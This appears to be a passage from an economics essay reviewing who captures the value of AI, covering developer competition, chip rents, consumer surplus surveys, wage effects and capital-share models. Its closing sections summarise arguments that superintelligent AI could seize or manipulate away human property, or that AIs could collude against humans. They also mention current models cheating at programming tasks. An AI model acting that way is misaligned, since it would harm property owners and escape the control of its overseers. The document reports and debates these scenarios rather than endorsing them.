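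The data are too weak for that conclusion. Du had prices but no sales volumes, and so estimated market shares from proxies. The classification is also out of date. Du calls a concentration index of 2,086 "moderately concentrated" because it is below 2,500, but the 2023 US antitrust guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Du also estimates that four firms hold 81 percent of the market.

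Du also finds that the prices of flagship models hardly fall, but this is weak evidence that developers keep their power at the top of the market. The paper defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls far enough stops counting as one. The trend also rests on only 12 observations.

The direction of Du's index is plausible, since it agrees with the OECD's count of developers. The level is little better than a guess.

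### Chips and clouds

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the chip makers' position is much stronger. AI chips took 9 percent of the output of TSMC's advanced N3 production lines in 2025, and analysts they cite expect 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies hold multi-year contracts for that capacity and for memory chips, and a newcomer cannot get equivalent contracts soon.

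In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia made $31.9 billion of net profit on $57 billion of revenue, a margin of 56%. No AI developer has reported a margin close to that.

One step in the argument that the rents go to the chip makers is doubtful. On this account, Nvidia and TSMC ration chips instead of raising prices until demand falls, because both want the market to grow. But if a chip is worth much more than its contract price, the difference goes to whoever holds the contract, which is often a cloud company. If a cloud company buys a chip for $30,000 that others would buy for $45,000, Nvidia earns its profit on the $30,000 and the cloud company gains the other $15,000.

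Cloud companies also profit from owning shares in some of their customers. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which quotes Amazon's filing. This paper gain depends on the same growth that Anthropic needs to pay Amazon for computing. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. If developers earn less than they expect, some of the new data centres will be worth less than they cost.

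The OECD is most worried about competition in chips and cloud computing. In 2023 Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics chips, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. Those figures are old, but the barriers to entry the OECD lists, such as high fixed costs and long development times, change slowly. It also warns that companies that own data centres, models and popular software can favour their own products, even while the price of AI falls.

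### Firms that put AI to work

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that better models add little in most jobs because something else limits the work. A tax authority could use AI to find suspicious returns, but an official still has to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. A newer model improves the search slightly and leaves the rest as slow as before. They also note that the United States spent $27 billion, starting in 2009, to move hospital records onto computers. More than a decade later, doctors spent about half their day on those records and a quarter with patients.

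Programmers abandon old models quickly, which counts against this claim, since they would have little reason to switch if a new version made little difference. But versions on OpenRouter lost none of their share of translation work, which is consistent with older models already doing that task well. Garicano and Saa-Requejo treat coding as an exception, and this evidence suggests it is a large one.

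Even if Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right about what is scarce, the firms that use AI may not keep the gain. Suppose AI cuts the cost of checking a contract from $1,000 to $300. The first law firm to reorganise its work around AI can go on charging $1,000 and keep the $700 difference. Once its rivals do the same, the price drops towards $300 and clients get the saving. A firm therefore keeps the gain only until its rivals copy its methods. If reorganising a business is as slow as Garicano and Saa-Requejo say, that could take years, whereas an AI developer keeps its gain for weeks or months.

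They advise Europe and other middle powers to use AI and to jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the best, so that no supplier can raise prices or cut them off. A reader objected in the comments that if selling models is such a poor business, Europe should not spend money entering it. But the shared model is partly insurance, so it could be worth its cost without ever making a profit. The objection still raises a fair question about cost, since Chinese companies already give away models of about that quality.

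### What American users gain

In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month in return for a stated sum. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had earlier asked people what they would accept to give up search engines and Facebook.

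They then fitted a curve to the share of people who refused each sum. If *p* is the sum, the share who would accept it is

1/(1 + (*m*/*p*)^β)

where *m* is the median, the sum at which half accept, and β measures how quickly more people accept as the sum rises. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, up to $500. The economists multiplied the mean by the number of adult users and by 12 months.

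| Survey | Mean per month | Median per month | Users | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a third survey, in July 2026, put the total value at $183 billion. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

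The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. The published mean and median for March imply a β of about 0.41. On that curve, about 27 percent of users would give up AI for a month for $1, and 29 percent would refuse $100. The half of users who value it least account for about 1 percent of the total value. The economists found that frequency of use predicts value better than anything else they measured. The median for regular users was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent ones.

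The total could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to the typical user. It also depends on answers to hypothetical questions from people who take online surveys. The $500 limit, however, lowers the total, since 12 percent of respondents refused even that amount.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users receive most of the benefit, because the surplus far exceeds the $14.2 billion that developers earned from consumers worldwide in 2025. That figure is a weak basis for comparison because it comes from a forecast that the research firm Gartner published in July 2025, and it leaves out what businesses pay, even though nearly half of the users surveyed also used AI for work. Anthropic alone took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Users probably still gain several times what developers earn from them, but a ratio of twelve to one is too high for 2026.

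No single developer could have charged people the full $124.50 either. The question was about losing every AI tool at once, and the average respondent used 2.6 of them, so someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini.

### A small share of a lasting gain

Nordhaus's formula for the innovator's share, α(*r* − *g*)/(*r* − *g* + λ), gives a rough idea of how much developers could keep as their advantages fade. The table uses his discount rate (*r*) and growth rate (*g*), with two decay rates (λ) from the OpenRouter study. The middle column sets α at 100 percent, which assumes the developer could at first charge for the entire gain, so it shows the most a developer could keep.

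| How fast the advantage fades | Most the developer could keep | Share kept if it captures 7% at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year (Nordhaus's value) | 26% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 a year (a developer's lead in capability) | 10% | 0.7% |
| 3.2 a year (one version's share of revenue) | 2% | 0.15% |

Nearly all of the gain from a lasting improvement would go to others, even if the developer captured all of it at first. The developer would keep about 2 percent if its advantage faded as fast as one version's share of revenue does, and about 10 percent if the advantage faded as slowly as a lead in capability does.

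These numbers illustrate the effect of short-lived advantages and are not estimates of anyone's profits. The formula assumes that the market grows by 3 percent a year, but OpenRouter's revenue has grown many times faster. Growth like that brings a developer many more dollars before its rivals catch up, but it also enlarges the gains that come afterwards, so the developer could make a larger profit while capturing an even smaller share.

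A series of short-lived advantages can also be reasonably profitable. With λ at 3.2, α at 7 percent and productivity growing as fast as the price of a given capability falls, Nordhaus's formula gives an average profit margin of about 4 percent. The developer has to keep improving its models to earn that margin, which is the treadmill Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe.

### Lower wages without lower prices

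Most of the optimism about users depends on competition. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), by the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, examines a case without it, in which a country buys its AI from a single foreign supplier and AI replaces some of the country's workers. The displaced workers move to other jobs, where the extra supply of labour pushes down pay.

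An example shows why the price of AI matters. A worker earns $100, of which she spends $50 on services that AI could provide and $50 on everything else. When AI arrives, her pay falls to $80.

| | AI sold at cost | AI sold by one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Her pay | $80 | $80 |
| Cost of the services that AI now provides | $10 | $40 |
| Cost of everything else | $50 | $50 |
| Cost of what she used to buy | $60 | $90 |

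If competing suppliers sell AI at cost, a displaced worker can buy everything she bought before and have $20 left. A single supplier only needs to undercut human workers, whose pay has fallen by a fifth, so it charges just under four-fifths of the old cost. In both cases firms buy the AI and she loses her old job, but with a single supplier she can no longer afford what she used to buy. The supplier's profit goes abroad, so it does not return to the country as other people's spending or taxes.

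Athey and Scott Morton point out that a higher price for AI may not protect workers. When a technology replaces a group of workers, a higher price normally helps them, because firms adopt less of it. But very cheap AI may already have replaced most of an industry's skilled workers, leaving mainly unskilled ones. A higher price then shrinks the industry, and unskilled workers lose jobs too. They lose when AI arrives and again when its supplier raises the price, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

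Regulating the supplier is also difficult. It can charge firms for each use, which raises prices, or charge them a fixed fee for access, which means fewer firms can afford to start. If a regulator limits only one fee, the supplier will raise the other, so the regulator would have to limit both. The paper also argues that governments should create productive work for the people AI displaces, for example in health care and education.

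The economic model describes a danger, but its central assumption does not fit today's market for AI models, where eight developers compete at the frontier and others give their models away. The assumption fits the chip market better. Customers pay for the whole supply chain, so a company with market power in chips or data centres could keep AI expensive even if developers made no profit. The economic model also does not estimate how many workers AI will displace or how far their pay would fall.

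### If AI replaces most labour

If AI and robots eventually do most of the work, income could go to the owners of AI models, who charge for their use, or to the owners of robots, data centres and power stations. If both groups face enough competition, prices could instead fall so far that no owner earns much.

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulated a country of 2,000 households in which machines take over nearly all tasks. He assumes that anyone can build more robots and data centres, so competition removes lasting profit from them. A foreign company owns the AI models, which nobody can copy, and charges a fee equal to a quarter of the value produced in office and other mental work.

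The fee is about 13 percent of the country's annual output. If the government does not tax it, the foreign company uses the money to buy up local businesses and ends up owning 69 percent of the country's capital. Wossnig compares several taxes.

| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
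| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The tax on robots does little because the lasting profit comes from the models. Competition has a larger effect. If free models and new developers push the fee for using models towards zero, the foreign share of capital also falls towards zero, but the government then has no fee to tax. Wages rise only a little, because the fee had come partly out of other owners' income.

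If residents own the AI company, as in the United States, the fee stays in the country and increases inequality there. The top tenth of households then hold 47 percent of wealth, compared with 44 percent when the owner is abroad.

Wossnig chose the size of the fee rather than estimating it, and he says profits of this kind do not yet exist. The 69 percent figure also depends on his assumption that foreigners can spend their fees only on the country's assets. When he lets them take payment in goods, the simulation gives a range for the foreign share. The simulation is therefore better for comparing taxes than for predicting who will own the assets of Britain, his main example.

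In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect the owners of capital to capture the value from advanced AI. Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality keeps rising unless a war or some other shock interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A rich family could keep buying hammers, but each extra hammer was worth less without more workers to use it. Machines that need no workers would remove that limit. Trammell and Patel conclude that inequality would then probably grow without end, and that the descendants of the most patient AI investors could eventually control whole galaxies.

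How far they are right depends on how easily machines replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard formula, output is

*Y* = (*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income and then grows a hundredfold, while the number of workers stays the same.

| σ | Capital's share of income afterwards | Wages afterwards |
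|---|---|---|
| 0.6: machines and workers need each other | 2% | 2.6 times as high |
| 2: machines easily replace workers | 83% | 4 times as high |

Workers in the second row get a much smaller share of income but earn four times as much, so pay can rise even as workers' share of income falls. This holds only while some work still needs people. If a machine can do everything a worker can, no employer will pay the worker more than the machine costs, and wages fall along with the price of machines.

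Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, challenges two of the essay's claims, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global tax on capital is then nearly the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He says the argument mixes up separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The rate of wear could matter a great deal. A data centre worth $100 million that earns $20 million a year but loses $18 million of its value leaves its owner only $2 million better off. The owners of such machines could collect nearly all of a country's income before replacement costs and still grow rich slowly. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, similarly complains that the wider debate often leaves its most important assumptions unstated.

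Trammell and Patel's conclusion therefore depends on machines replacing workers almost completely and continuing to earn well as their number grows, while Wossnig's depends on nobody being able to copy the models. If models become commodities and anyone can build the machines, neither model owners nor machine owners have much power over prices, and the gains go to buyers. Buyers would still need an income, which was the weak point in Frase's society of replicators. Land, minerals and anything else machines cannot produce would also keep their price, and their owners could capture much of the gain.

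### Would property rights survive?

All these predictions assume that shares in an AI company will still be honored. Lermen thinks this is very unlikely once AI becomes far more capable than people. In *On Owning Galaxies*, he argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only while somebody has the power to enforce them. The Aztecs' wealth didn't protect them from the Spanish, who were stronger and took their gold. An AI with that much power would have little reason to give the universe to shareholders.

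He also rejects some less extreme outcomes. An AI that obeyed the letter of the law could still persuade people to sign away their property. Several powerful AIs might respect one another's property, as countries keep treaties, but leave humans out of the agreement. And an AI that cared about everyone's interests would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

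The writer Scott Alexander replied that property could survive if developers succeed in making AI follow their instructions. Developers already instruct their models to serve users, obey the law and defer to the company, much as they would a good employee. If progress is fast, nobody may have time to replace those instructions with something more ambitious. The people in charge would also be rich, so they would have reason to keep a system in which money has value. He agrees that nobody gets anything if the AI pursues goals of its own.

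Critics answered that today's models still cheat at programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed their rules. Others thought a chief executive could quietly rewrite the rules for personal benefit. Alexander doubted this because many employees would have to stay silent, and several safety teams have already left OpenAI and founded competitors. Someone else asked whether a whole company might do it together, which his argument does not rule out.

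Alexander and Lermen disagree less than they seem to, since both think property rights would depend on who controls the AI and what those people want. Neither thinks owning shares would be enough by itself to protect an owner's claim. Demsetz's theory supports a similar conclusion, because he expected property rights to last where they benefit the people able to enforce them. Those people have so far needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but would need them much less in an automated economy.

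Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, suggests letting AIs own property so that they would have something to lose from a rebellion that destroyed the property system. He argues that taking property is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears being next. This argument works best when it is hard to tell who would be safe. Humans and AIs are easy to tell apart, so a group of AIs could agree to take from humans without much fear for their own property. Lermen predicts such an agreement. Assadi's proposal would be stronger if humans and AIs owned things jointly, since nobody could then take one side's share without damaging the other's.
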